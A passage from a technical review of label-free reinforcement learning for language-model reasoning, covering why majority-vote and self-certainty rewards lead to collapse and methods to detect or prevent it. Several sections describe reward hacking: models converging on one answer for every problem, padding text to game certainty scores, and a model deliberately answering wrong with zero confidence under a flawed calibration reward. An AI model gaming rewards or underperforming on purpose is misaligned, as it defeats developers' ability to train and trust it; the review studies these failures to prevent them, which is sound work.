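removes the noise from the choice of problems and estimates the cosine for an unlimited batch. Because it is a ratio of estimates, it can come out slightly above 1. At the start of training, they obtained:

| Model | Gold and gold | Majority vote and gold | Noise-corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
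| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

On all five models, the expected majority-vote update pointed in the gold direction, within the precision of the data. The errors also had very little alignment with each other. On Qwen3-4B-Base, their alignment averaged 0.0002 to 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward, compared with 0.007 to 0.022 for gold gradients.

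These comparisons leave out problems on which every response had the same gold reward, which was 92 of the 256 problems in the first Qwen3-4B-Base batch. The model never solved some of these problems, so the gold reward gives no signal on them, but a majority vote still pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Including all 256 problems changed the corrected cosine only slightly, to 0.985, but in that single batch misdirection rose from 43% to 75% of the length of the gold update. The component along the gold direction also grew, so by the same decomposition the uncorrected cosine fell only from about 0.93 to 0.89.

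Part of the agreement may concern the form of the answers more than the mathematics. At the first update, a third of the responses had no answer that the program could extract. Both rewards give such responses zero, so both train the model to finish with a readable answer. This would help explain why a problem's own wrong label contributed slightly to the gold direction on that problem instead of opposing it. It would also fit an anomaly for which Wilson and colleagues say they have no explanation. At update 10, gold gradients were much less aligned with each other than at the start or at update 20, and unreadable answers were also rarest. Three checkpoints are too few to establish the link.

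### Random errors and shared errors

Wilson and colleagues corrupted gold rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base to separate the effect of the number of errors from that of their coherence. They flipped the same proportion of rewards either at random or by a rule that took rewards away from the longest correct responses and gave them to the shortest incorrect ones. The table gives the noise-corrected cosine between each corrupted update and the gold update.

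| Rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

If rewards are flipped at random with probability $\varepsilon$, a reward $r$ becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)r + \varepsilon$ on average. Subtracting the group average removes the constant $\varepsilon$, so every expected advantage is $1-2\varepsilon$ times its original value. Flipping 30% of the rewards therefore leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged but makes the update 60% smaller, and many optimizers largely compensate for a constant change in size. By contrast, the length rule favours shorter responses on every problem, and when 30% of its rewards are wrong, the update points slightly away from the gold direction.

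Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of these responses and had a cosine of 0.997. Unlike a random flip, one wrong majority affects a whole group of responses to the same problem. These errors still cancel across problems if each problem has its own wrong answer.

Certainty-based rewards are more prone to shared errors because a preference for confident wording applies to every problem. For self-certainty, the corrected cosine was 0.90 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base but only 0.54 on Qwen2.5-7B. Controlling for response length raised the Qwen2.5-7B figure to 0.96, so length explained most of the gap. With the same control, the cosine was still only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models.

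A reward with more coherent errors does not always do more harm. The errors of a separately trained reward model were more aligned with each other than those of the length rule (0.054 compared with 0.042 to 0.048), yet its update had a cosine of 0.982 with the gold update. Errors that share a direction do little damage if they are small, or if they lie mostly along the gold update and so mainly change its length rather than its direction.

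### Gold rewards still end ahead

Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of problems, once with gold rewards and once with majority-vote rewards. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH500, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. After 20 majority-vote updates, 13 of these (20%) had a correct one, whereas resampling responses from one model would correct about 7%. Only 3 of the other 68 went from right to wrong. Almost none of these problems appeared in the training set, so the corrections came from training on other problems, which a theory that treats each problem separately cannot explain.

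Gold rewards nevertheless produced the better model. On MATH500, the majority answer among 64 responses was correct on 74.7% of problems before training, 77.2% after 20 updates with majority-vote rewards, and 84.5% after 20 updates with gold rewards. Single-response accuracy rose by similar amounts, 23.7 percentage points with majority-vote rewards and 26.2 with gold rewards. Majority-vote rewards had mainly trained the model to give its majority answer more often, while gold rewards had also made that answer correct on more problems.

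Doubling the batch to 512 problems didn't close the gap, so misdirection within each batch doesn't explain it. One possible explanation is that errors build up from one update to the next. Across updates 3 to 11, the total errors of different updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold gradients. The accumulated error grew roughly as the number of updates to the power 0.59, slightly faster than a random walk, while the gold signal grew roughly as the number of updates to the power 0.76.

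If those rates continued, the accumulated error would shrink relative to the gold signal. A collapse would then require the errors to become more coherent later. The runs lasted only 26 updates, too few to show whether that happens. The experiment also trained only one Qwen model, with two runs for each reward.

### How a shared direction can grow

Ding, in another preprint from October 2026, describes a way for errors to become coherent even when they start out balanced. His model has $N$ problems, each with two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + on problem $i$ are

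$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, whereas $v$ affects all of them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of $v$'s effect. In a language model, $v$ could stand for a preference for short answers or for a particular number.

Training on a problem pushes its log-odds at the average rate $F(z)$, the drift equation for majority voting on a single problem. The parameter $u_i$ changes only when problem $i$ is in the batch, so it receives $1/N$ of the training signal. Every problem moves $v$. With learning rate $\eta$, the average change is therefore

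$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}F(z_j).$$

The first term sharpens each problem towards its own majority answer, and takes longer as $N$ grows. The second term is the same for all problems, and $\lambda$ appears in it twice because $\lambda$ determines both how strongly a problem moves $v$ and how strongly $v$ moves the problem.

Suppose half the problems prefer + and half prefer −, all with the same confidence, so that their log-odds are $a$ or $-a$. The second term is then zero because the two halves cancel. Now let a little sampling noise shift every problem by $w$ towards +. The average drift becomes

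$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(a+w) - F(a-w)\big] \approx F'(a)\,w.$$

If $F'(a)$ is positive, the shift strengthens the push from the + problems and weakens the push from the − problems, so the shift grows. With three rollouts per vote, $F'(a)$ is positive while the preferred answer's probability is below 0.79, so a shared bias can grow when the model is still undecided on the problems. Above 0.79, $F$ falls as confidence rises, and the problems damp the shift.

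This mechanism is compatible with Wilson and colleagues' measurements. Errors that cancel at one update may not cancel at later ones, because a majority-vote reward depends on the model's current answers. Once the model favours the same answer on many problems, that answer wins more votes and the errors start to push the model in a common direction.

### The critical number of problems

Whether the shared bias takes over depends on a race. While it grows, each problem is also becoming more confident in its own answer and will eventually leave the vulnerable range. The two rates are

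$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \eta\lambda^2F'(a)\,w, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(a).$$

Dividing the first by the second removes time:

$$\frac{d\ln w}{da} = \lambda^2 N\,\frac{F'(a)}{F(a)}.$$

Integrating from the initial confidence $a$ up to the point where $F$ reaches its maximum $F_{\max}$ gives the logarithm of the total amplification,

$$\Lambda = \lambda^2 N \ln\frac{F_{\max}}{F(a)}.$$

More problems mean more amplification because each one takes longer to decide. Collapse occurs when $\Lambda$ exceeds a critical value $\Lambda_c$, large enough for sampling noise to overturn the problems that prefer the other answer. The critical number of problems is therefore

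$$N_c = \frac{\Lambda_c}{\lambda^2\ln\big(F_{\max}/F(a)\big)}.$$

Take $\lambda = 0.1$ and $a = 0.5$, so each preferred answer has a probability of 0.62. Then $F(a) = 0.0576$ and $F_{\max} = 0.0962$, and the logarithm of their ratio is 0.514. Ding found in simulations that $\Lambda_c$ is about 2.6, which gives

$$N_c = \frac{2.6}{0.01 \times 0.514} \approx 506.$$

With 128 problems, an initial bias would less than double. With 506 it would grow by a factor of 13, and with 1,024 by a factor of about 190. A curve fitted to the simulated runs at these settings put the transition at 536 problems. In one run with more problems than that, the majority-vote reward approached 1 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because every problem ended with the same answer.

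The figures 506 and 536 agree partly because the value 2.6 came from a set of simulations that includes these. Better evidence for the formula is that the fitted $\Lambda_c$ stayed between 2.1 and 3.6 across seven values of $\lambda$ and five levels of initial confidence, while the critical number ranged from 60 to 8,740 problems. With a single constant, the formula therefore captures most of the variation within the simplified model.

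The formula also predicts that less confident models collapse with fewer problems, which is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that models with higher initial entropy often did worse. In the simulations, no model collapsed if its preferred answer had a probability above 0.79 on every problem, even when training lasted ten times as long.

Real networks can have a second kind of coupling, in which training that makes the network more confident on one problem also makes it more confident in its different answers to the others. This speeds up sharpening and so raises the critical number of problems. In the simulations, when this coupling was strong enough, no number of problems caused a collapse. The transfer test by He and colleagues, where training on one problem sharpened the model's answers to two others, is an example in a language model.

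### A test on a small Transformer

Ding tested the theory on a two-layer Transformer, a much smaller version of the kind of network behind language models. Each problem was a string of six digits, and the network had to say whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. He trained it briefly with labels, then with majority votes among three sampled answers. He did 924 runs in 22 conditions, with 16 to 2,048 training problems.

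The clearest result comes from changing the network's structure. Ding ran the network on each input and on a copy with the two halves swapped, then used the difference between the outputs, so any change that favoured the same answer on every input cancelled out. None of these 168 runs collapsed. When he added back a strong enough shared parameter, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that, in this network, giving every problem the same answer requires a direction that all problems share.

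The simulation did less well at predicting which other networks would collapse. Ding measured each network's couplings and confidence before majority-vote training and used them as inputs to the simulation. He counted a prediction as right if it and the observed share of collapsed runs were both above one half or both below it. The predictions were right in 71% of cases, but always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The simulation was better at ranking networks by their risk of collapse, though much of that success came from distinguishing the version with no shared direction from the others.

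In 43 cases, the simulation predicted stability but the network usually collapsed. The reverse happened in only one case. One confident network had a predicted amplification of zero to three decimal places, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Some of the wrong predictions arose because training changed the couplings. In one network, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 within the first pass through the data. The confident network's couplings changed much less, so its collapses need another explanation.

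Ding also tried to prevent the collapse by adding a bonus for high entropy in the answers pooled across a batch, which penalizes the model for giving + or − too often. The theory predicted that a weight of 0.5 would be enough, and none of the 24 runs at or above that weight ended with one answer for every problem. But accuracy still fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, because the network had learned to divide the problems evenly between + and − by an arbitrary rule. Ding explains that the parameters have other shared directions, which move some problems towards + and others towards −, and that the strongest of these determined the answers once the bonus had blocked the direction that moves all problems towards the same answer.

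Varied final answers would rule out the simplest collapse, in which a language model gives the same answer to every problem, but the model could still be following a rule unrelated to the task.

### How far the theory applies to language models

Ding designed his theory to explain why, in experiments by He and colleagues, training runs were stable on 128 problems or fewer but unstable on 512 or more. They describe the changes to the policy as local in the smaller runs and systematic in the larger ones.

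The critical number of 506 falls between 128 and 512 only because of the chosen value of $\lambda$. In simulations, the critical number was 5,750 problems with $\lambda = 0.035$ and 60 with $\lambda = 0.28$. It also depends on the optimizer. With Adam, the usual choice for language models, $\lambda^2N_c$ was about 35 in the simulations, which would put the critical number at roughly 3,500 problems for $\lambda = 0.1$. Ding tested no pretrained language model and calls such a test the most important next step.

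Measurements by Wilson and colleagues suggest that the coupling in language models is much stronger than in the worked example. In the example, where $\lambda = 0.1$, training on one problem moves another problem's log-odds about a hundredth as far as its own. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a step on another problem changed the model's output on a given problem more than half as much as a step on that problem itself. If all of this coupling pushed every problem towards the same answer, the formula would put the threshold below ten problems for equally undecided models. But runs on 32 and 128 problems were stable, so much of the coupling probably sharpens the other problems' own answers or changes something other than the answer, such as the wording.

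A simpler explanation also fits the effect of dataset size: with few problems, the rollouts soon all agree and training stops changing the model. Ding's theory includes this, since problems the model is already confident about barely change it, but also explains why training on large datasets ends with the model giving a single answer. Distinguishing the two explanations would require measuring during training whether the errors develop a common direction before accuracy falls.

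### Removing the wrong labels

If wrong majorities cause the collapse, removing them should prevent it. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It compared three versions of GRPO: one with gold rewards, one with majority-vote rewards, and one with majority-vote rewards after masking every problem whose pseudo-label was wrong.

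With ordinary majority voting, performance improved and then dropped sharply. The accuracy of the pseudo-labels had declined steadily before the drop. Masking the wrong labels kept training stable, which shows that they were a cause of the drop. The rewards that remain after masking are exactly the gold rewards for problems with a correct majority. Masking requires the answer key, so it isn't a way to train without labels.

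The masking result also limits how far the results of Wilson and colleagues extend. If the errors had kept cancelling, masking them would have barely changed the direction of training. On these models, the errors evidently stopped cancelling at some point, or a small common component built up. The result fits Ding's mechanism because, with masking, a model that gives every problem the same answer is rewarded only where that answer happens to be correct. It doesn't confirm the mechanism, since masking would also prevent harm from other kinds of error.

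A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues used gold labels for 20% of the problems and majority votes for the rest, choosing which problems to label in four different ways. With all four, the model did better when trained only on the labelled problems. Over two passes through the training data, the majority-vote problems did more harm than good, although at the start of training their updates might well have pointed in the same direction as updates from gold labels.

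Shafayat and colleagues found that keeping the pseudo-labels fixed made training much more stable, but Wilson and colleagues found that it made individual updates worse. At update 20, labels from the original model were almost as accurate as labels from the current model (33% versus 35%), but they produced only 63% of the gold component of the update, compared with 98% for the current labels. They also turned the update about 25 degrees away from the gold direction, compared with 14 for the current labels. Fixed labels can therefore be safer over a long run even if they make each update worse.

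### Does revisiting problems do harm?

In one of the two October preprints, Wilson and colleagues expect wrong labels to do more harm when a model returns to the same problems, because the same errors then add up instead of cancelling. They recommend fresh and varied problems. In the other, Ding expects the danger to grow with the number of problems and suggests training in small chunks. The experiments by He and colleagues support Ding's view, since the small sets, whose problems came up repeatedly, were the stable ones. Even training on the 32 problems whose majority answers were mostly wrong caused no collapse.

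Wilson and colleagues did not test their prediction. Their runs used at most 6,656 of the 29,000 available problems, so no problem had to be repeated. Repetition doesn't seem to be necessary for collapse, since accuracy in Shafayat and colleagues' long training run began to fall within the first pass through the data.

Part of the conflict may come from using one word for two kinds of harm. Repeated visits to a problem can make the model certain of a wrong answer there without affecting its answers to other problems. Majority voting ends this process once the rollouts agree, but self-certainty does not, which may be why accuracy fell when Jin and colleagues used self-certainty on only 279 programming problems. The prediction about repeated visits may therefore hold for certainty-based rewards but not for majority voting on small sets.

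One result does suggest that repetition can be harmful when pseudo-labels come from a majority vote. He and colleagues trained a model with fixed votes on 1,024 problems, and it ended with no correct answers on the benchmarks. Fixing the votes removed the feedback in Ding's model, but reusing old rollouts may have contributed to the failure. A fairer test would generate new rollouts at every update and vary only the number of different problems, holding constant the number of updates and the share of wrong majorities.

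## How to predict the failure and prevent it

Developers can easily check whether confidence tracks correctness if they have an answer key. They can sample several responses to each problem and compare the rewards of the correct and incorrect ones. But they turn to confidence rewards because they have no answer key, which makes this check hardest to run in the cases that most need it.

About 100 labelled problems are enough to monitor training for a collapse in accuracy. If the model answers each problem once, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the measurement can reveal a drop of tens of points but not a slow loss of two or three. The monitoring problems have to resemble the training problems, and the model must not train on them.

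### Warning signs that need no labels

Reward hacking often shows up in quantities that training software already records. The majority-vote reward and the KL divergence can jump when a model starts giving the same answer to every problem, and responses can become much shorter under certainty-based rewards. Developers can also count how often each final answer occurs in a batch to detect when unrelated problems start getting the same answer.

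A rise in the confidence score is a poor warning sign of failure because training is supposed to raise it. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with self-certainty as the reward. Between updates 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose by only 12%, from 55.0 to 61.5, while accuracy on held-out problems fell from 73.4% to zero.

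Repetition was a clearer sign. With the same reward, the most frequent word made up 9.1% of an average response at the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and 11.5% at the last one. One late response repeatedly listed and rechecked the divisors of 284 but left out 142, although the model had worked out 284/2 = 142 earlier in the response. Its self-certainty was 101.6, compared with 93.7 at the best checkpoint.

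A sudden change in KL divergence is more informative than its level, because no fixed level separates safe runs from unsafe ones. He et al. measured small values both in a stable run on 32 problems (0.057 after 600 updates) and in a collapsed run on 512 problems (about twice that).

None of these signs reveals a stable majority that is confident and wrong. He and colleagues did one run on 32 random problems from DAPO and another on 32 problems where the majority answer among 64 responses was wrong, usually with a share above 40%. In both runs, the rollouts moved towards full agreement. The gold reward stayed high in the first run, but in the second, no majority answer was correct after 100 updates. A developer who could see only the agreement would have had no reason to trust one run more than the other.

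### The Model Collapse Step

He et al. propose a short trial run to judge a model in advance. They train the model with majority-vote rewards until it collapses, which they define as reward accuracy (the share of majority-vote rewards that equal the gold reward) falling below 1%. The update at which this happens is the Model Collapse Step. A model whose confidence is a better guide to correctness should collapse later. They use the step mainly to predict how much a model would gain from training with gold rewards, so that developers can choose a base model without fully training every candidate.

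Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those with a later Model Collapse Step generally gained more on AIME 2024 from one pass through DAPO with gold rewards. The step predicted this gain better than a common alternative, which subtracts a model's success rate in one attempt from its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. The alternative also fails on multiple-choice questions, where repeated guessing eventually finds the right option.

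To save time, He and colleagues hastened the collapse by splitting each batch into mini-batches of one. The seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 updates. By their estimate, the trial runs used 1.19 billion tokens, 5.6 times fewer than the 6.66 billion needed to train all seven with gold rewards. That estimate assumes 32 problems per update. With 64, the default in their appendix, the trial runs would use only 2.8 times fewer tokens.

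The seven values also fall into two groups, because three models collapsed by update 22 and the other four lasted beyond update 110. The step could therefore correlate strongly with the gain even if it ranked the models within each group poorly.

Finding the Model Collapse Step, as He and colleagues define it, requires reference answers, although they state that the method requires no labels. The step depends on reward accuracy, which, according to their appendix, compares each majority-vote reward with a reward computed from the reference answer. The trial run itself trains without labels, and the method needs fewer labels than full training. At 32 problems per update, the longest trial run used at most 6,240 problems, compared with about 17,000 in DAPO.

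It may be possible to make this prediction without labels. In practice, reward accuracy falls below 1% when nearly all the rollouts agree on wrong answers, often the same one for every problem. Instead of measuring reward accuracy, developers could record when a single answer takes over the batch, but they would first need to test whether that moment predicts the gain equally well.

The Model Collapse Step is also not useful for deciding when to stop training, because accuracy is already far below its peak by the time 99% of the rewards are wrong.

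### Stopping early and training on small sets

Accuracy usually rises before it falls, so the easiest remedy is to keep a checkpoint from before the decline. Finding the best checkpoint requires a labelled validation set. Without labels, developers can only set the number of updates in advance, based on an earlier run with a similar model and similar problems.

That limit should be set in updates rather than passes through the data. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for one pass on each of four mathematics datasets. On the two larger datasets, with about 40,000 and 56,000 problems, the model was clearly hacking the reward by the end. On the two smaller ones, with about 8,000 and 17,000, its performance was still steady or rising. At 64 problems per update, one pass takes 125 updates on the smallest dataset and 875 on the largest.

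A safe number of updates for one configuration may be far too many for another. He and colleagues varied the settings for majority voting on DAPO, where one pass takes about 270 updates:

| Setting | Effect on the run |
|---|---|
| 8 rollouts per problem or fewer | No collapse within one pass |
| 16 rollouts | Collapse within 220 updates |
| 32 rollouts | Collapse within 180 updates |
| Mini-batches of one | Collapse within 20 updates |
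| KL penalty with a weight of 0.005 | Collapse about 40 updates later |
| Sampling temperature of 1.2 instead of 1.0 | Later decline, but a lower peak |

The model collapsed sooner with more rollouts, even though more rollouts make a majority vote more reliable. He et al. suggest that a larger group of rollouts strengthens the majority signal and so speeds up convergence.

Another way to limit the run is test-time training, in which the model trains only on the unlabelled problems it has to answer. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority-vote rewards on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, using all 40 in every update. Accuracy rose on both AMC and AIME 2024, and the run did not collapse. When they trained on DAPO with the same batch size, accuracy rose and then fell. These results fit their finding that training with majority-vote rewards was stable on sets of up to 128 problems.

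Whether test-time training is safe depends on the reward as well as the size of the set. When Lu and colleagues used self-certainty for test-time training of Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 45.4% midway through the run, then fell to 42.7% after 40 updates. Jin and colleagues saw a similar decline on their small set of programming problems because self-certainty, unlike majority voting, keeps changing the model even when its rollouts agree.

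### Making agreement harder to fake

In ordinary majority voting, the same rollouts determine the pseudo-label and are rewarded for matching it. The methods in *Co-rewarding* use separate rollouts for each role. In version I, Zhang and colleagues reword each question without changing its meaning, and the model answers both forms. The majority answer to the reworded question becomes the pseudo-label for the original, and vice versa. An answer that depends on how the question is worded therefore earns less reward, but a misconception that leads to the same wrong answer on both forms is still rewarded.

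In version II, the pseudo-labels come from a teacher, a second copy of the model that changes more slowly. After each update, the teacher's parameters $\tilde\theta$ move a little towards the policy's parameters $\theta$:

$$\tilde\theta \leftarrow \alpha\,\tilde\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.99, for example, the teacher reflects roughly the last 100 updates. Zhang and colleagues increase $\alpha$ during training, so the teacher changes quickly at first and slowly later. Its pseudo-labels are a compromise between the original model's and the current policy's. Version III combines both ideas by using the teacher's answers to one form of the question as labels for the other.

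Suppose the policy drifts towards answering 0, and 0 becomes the most common answer to some problem. Ordinary voting immediately rewards 0. With a slow teacher, the pseudo-label is still the earlier answer, so the update pushes the policy back towards it. With reworded questions, 0 is rewarded only if it is also the most common answer to the reworded problem. The three versions make it harder for the policy to start answering 0 to every question, but a policy that does so in every wording still gets full reward once the teacher also answers 0.

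Training Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH gave these accuracies:

| Reward in training | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 82.6% | 87.3% | 54.2% | 17.2% |
| Majority vote | 79.8% | 89.8% | 49.1% | 15.8% |
| I: reworded questions | 81.2% | 93.7% | 51.2% | 15.1% |
| II: slow teacher | 80.8% | 92.4% | 53.5% | 14.5% |
| III: both | 81.4% | 91.0% | 54.1% | 13.3% |

All three versions beat majority voting on the first three benchmarks but did worse on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Zhang and colleagues report stable training in every set-up, but their runs lasted only a few hundred updates. Ordinary majority voting with carefully chosen settings has lasted about 1,000 updates before collapsing, so longer runs would be a better test of stability.

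#### Selective Internal Feedback

Lu and colleagues' Selective Internal Feedback (SIF) keeps self-certainty as the signal but rewards a response only when its advantage over other responses is consistent. SIF computes the self-certainty of every token in a response, sorts the tokens from most to least certain, and averages the scores in ten windows spread along the sorted list. One response beats another if it has the higher average in at least eight of the ten windows. A response receives a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other eligible responses to the same problem, and 0 otherwise.

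SIF excludes responses shorter than 550 tokens from the update and skips a problem if all the remaining responses have the same reward. A few extremely certain passages therefore cannot by themselves make one response score higher than another, although they can when the reward is a simple average.

Lu and colleagues trained three models on MATH and averaged their accuracy over 12 benchmarks in mathematics and science. They evaluated SIF at its last checkpoint and the other methods at the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy:

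| Model | Before | Self-certainty | Majority vote | SIF | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

SIF beat self-certainty on all three models, even though the self-certainty runs used labels for early stopping. It beat gold rewards only on the Qwen models. Some Qwen models improve even with random rewards, so a random-reward control would help show how much of this gain comes from the information in SIF.

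Simpler changes did not reproduce the result on Qwen3-1.7B. Rewarding the two most self-certain responses in each group gave a peak accuracy of 75.9%, but accuracy fell to 65.5% by update 40, compared with 76.4% for SIF, and eventually to 6.1%. Randomly discarding 10% to 40% of the responses while keeping the self-certainty reward led to final accuracies between 0% and 15.1%.

SIF slowed the decline but didn't fully prevent it. With SIF, accuracy on the training batches fell from 75.2% midway through training to 71.1% at the end, while with self-certainty it fell from 68.6% to 24.6%. At the end, 73.3% of the responses SIF kept were correct, slightly more than in the whole batch. But SIF gives many of the responses it keeps a reward of 0, so this figure doesn't show whether it rewards the correct responses to a given problem.

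The rule can also still reward padding. If a response adds a block of very predictable text, the new tokens go to the top of the sorted list and push the others down. Nine of the ten windows then cover tokens with higher confidence than before, while the last covers the same ones. The padded response therefore beats the original in nine windows, and it needs only eight to win. In the reported runs, repetition grew only a little, with the most frequent word's share of a response rising from 9.4% to 10.1%.

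### Buying a few labels

Developers who can afford some labels have to decide which problems to spend them on. Wang and colleagues measure the value of a label by how much it would change the update. Their corrective advantage gap is the distance between the advantages $A$ that the gold reward gives to the $G$ rollouts and the advantages $\tilde A$ that the majority vote gives. When both rewards vary within the group, the distance works out as

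$$\|A - \tilde A\|_2 = \sqrt{2G\,(1-\rho)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the majority-vote reward and correctness on that problem.

Suppose 7 of 16 rollouts give a wrong majority answer. If five others are correct, $\rho$ is −0.59 and the gap is 7.1. If only one is correct, the gap is 6.3. If none is correct, every gold advantage is zero and the gap is 4. When the majority is right, the gap is zero because the label would change nothing. Labels are therefore most valuable on problems where the correct answer is a strong runner-up. Under the covariance condition, a wrong vote also does the most damage on these problems.

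Computing the gap requires the label, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to estimate it. Their method, CARE, first estimates the probability that each majority answer is right. Where that probability is highest, CARE keeps the majority answer as the pseudo-label and multiplies the advantages by the probability. For the remaining problems, it predicts the gap, obtains labels where the predicted gap is largest, and drops the others from the update. The classifiers use the model's internal state, the response lengths and how the votes divide, and they learn from the labels that CARE obtains.

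The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after two passes through DAPO. CARE and random selection could use labels for 20% of the problems.

| Model | Before | Majority vote | Random 20% labelled | CARE | All labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.9% | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7% | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4% | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

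CARE closed between 55% and 88% of the gap between majority voting and gold rewards. Labelling a random 20% of the problems hardly helped, because the wrong pseudo-labels on the others remained.

Dropping unreliable problems seems to be as important as choosing which ones to label. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that picked problems to label by the true gap, which identifies the most valuable labels perfectly, but kept the pseudo-labels on all the others. It averaged 22.8%, 35.0% and 39.5% on the three models, below CARE each time. On the 4B model, CARE worked best when it kept pseudo-labels for 25% of the problems. Another 20% were labelled, so CARE dropped more than half the dataset.

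Removing the pseudo-labels that CARE keeps lowered accuracy on every model, so they do contribute something. In effect, CARE uses the classifiers to estimate when the model's agreement is reliable, rather than treating it as always reliable.

This measurement can miss confident errors, because CARE requests labels only for problems that it has already flagged as unreliable. If it fails to flag some kind of confident error, it will seldom request the labels that would expose the mistake. Using a small share of the labels to check a random sample of unflagged answers would reduce that risk.

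### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training with labels can also directly teach a model to match its confidence to its correctness. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al.) proposed RLCR, in which the model states a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1 along with its answer. The reward is correctness (1 or 0) minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between $c$ and correctness. A correct answer therefore earns $1-(1-c)^2$ and an incorrect one earns $-c^2$.

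Suppose the model's answer to a certain kind of question is correct 60% of the time. It could state a confidence of 0.9 or 0.6:

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if incorrect | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |

The higher confidence earns more when the answer is right, but it loses so much when the answer is wrong that the accurate figure of 0.6 does better on average. In general, if the answer is correct with probability $p$, the average reward is

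$$p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The model maximizes this by stating $c = p$, which gives a reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, answering more accurately also increases the reward.

A small change to the reward can destroy the second incentive. If the Brier score's weight is doubled, an accurately stated confidence earns $p(2p-1)$ on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. The model then does better on hard questions by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which earns zero. If the Brier score is the whole reward, this strategy always earns at least as much as an honest attempt.

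Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards avoid this. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a correct answer and $g(c)$ the reward for an incorrect one, both with continuous derivatives. The reward gives no incentive to misstate confidence or to answer wrongly on purpose if and only if:

- some function $h(c) \le 0$ satisfies $f'(c) = (c-1)\,h(c)$ and $g'(c) = c\,h(c)$, and
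- $f \ge g$ as the confidence approaches zero.

Under the first condition, the average reward changes with $c$ at the rate $h(c)(c-p)$. If $h$ is negative, the reward rises until $c$ reaches $p$ and then falls, so it is highest when the confidence is accurate. The first condition also means $f-g$ never decreases as $c$ grows, so if a correct answer receives at least as much reward as an incorrect one at the lowest confidence, it does at every confidence. RLCR's reward meets both conditions, with $h = -2$ and $f = g = 0$ at zero confidence. Doubling the Brier score breaks the second condition, because at zero confidence $f$ becomes −1 while $g$ stays at 0.

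Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with these rewards, using labels throughout. In one dataset, they removed two of the sources that accompany each HotpotQA question, which made some questions much harder. The accuracies were:

| Reward in training | Altered HotpotQA, easy | Altered HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, medium | BigMath, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 39.4% | 75.5% |
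| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 20.3% | 38.0% | 74.8% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 75.2% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double Brier score, accuracy on the altered HotpotQA fell by more than half on hard questions and by about a sixth on easy ones, as the theory predicts. Tan and colleagues found that a model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward did no harm on BigMath, so training does not always exploit a flaw in a reward.

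These methods reward confidence for being accurate rather than high, so they need labels throughout training. If developers later removed the labels and rewarded the stated number itself, the model could earn the maximum reward by always stating a confidence of 1. Developers could more plausibly train the model's confidence on labelled problems and then use it to filter pseudo-labels on similar unlabelled ones. Tan and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration but did not test this use.

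### Checking the answer instead of the confidence

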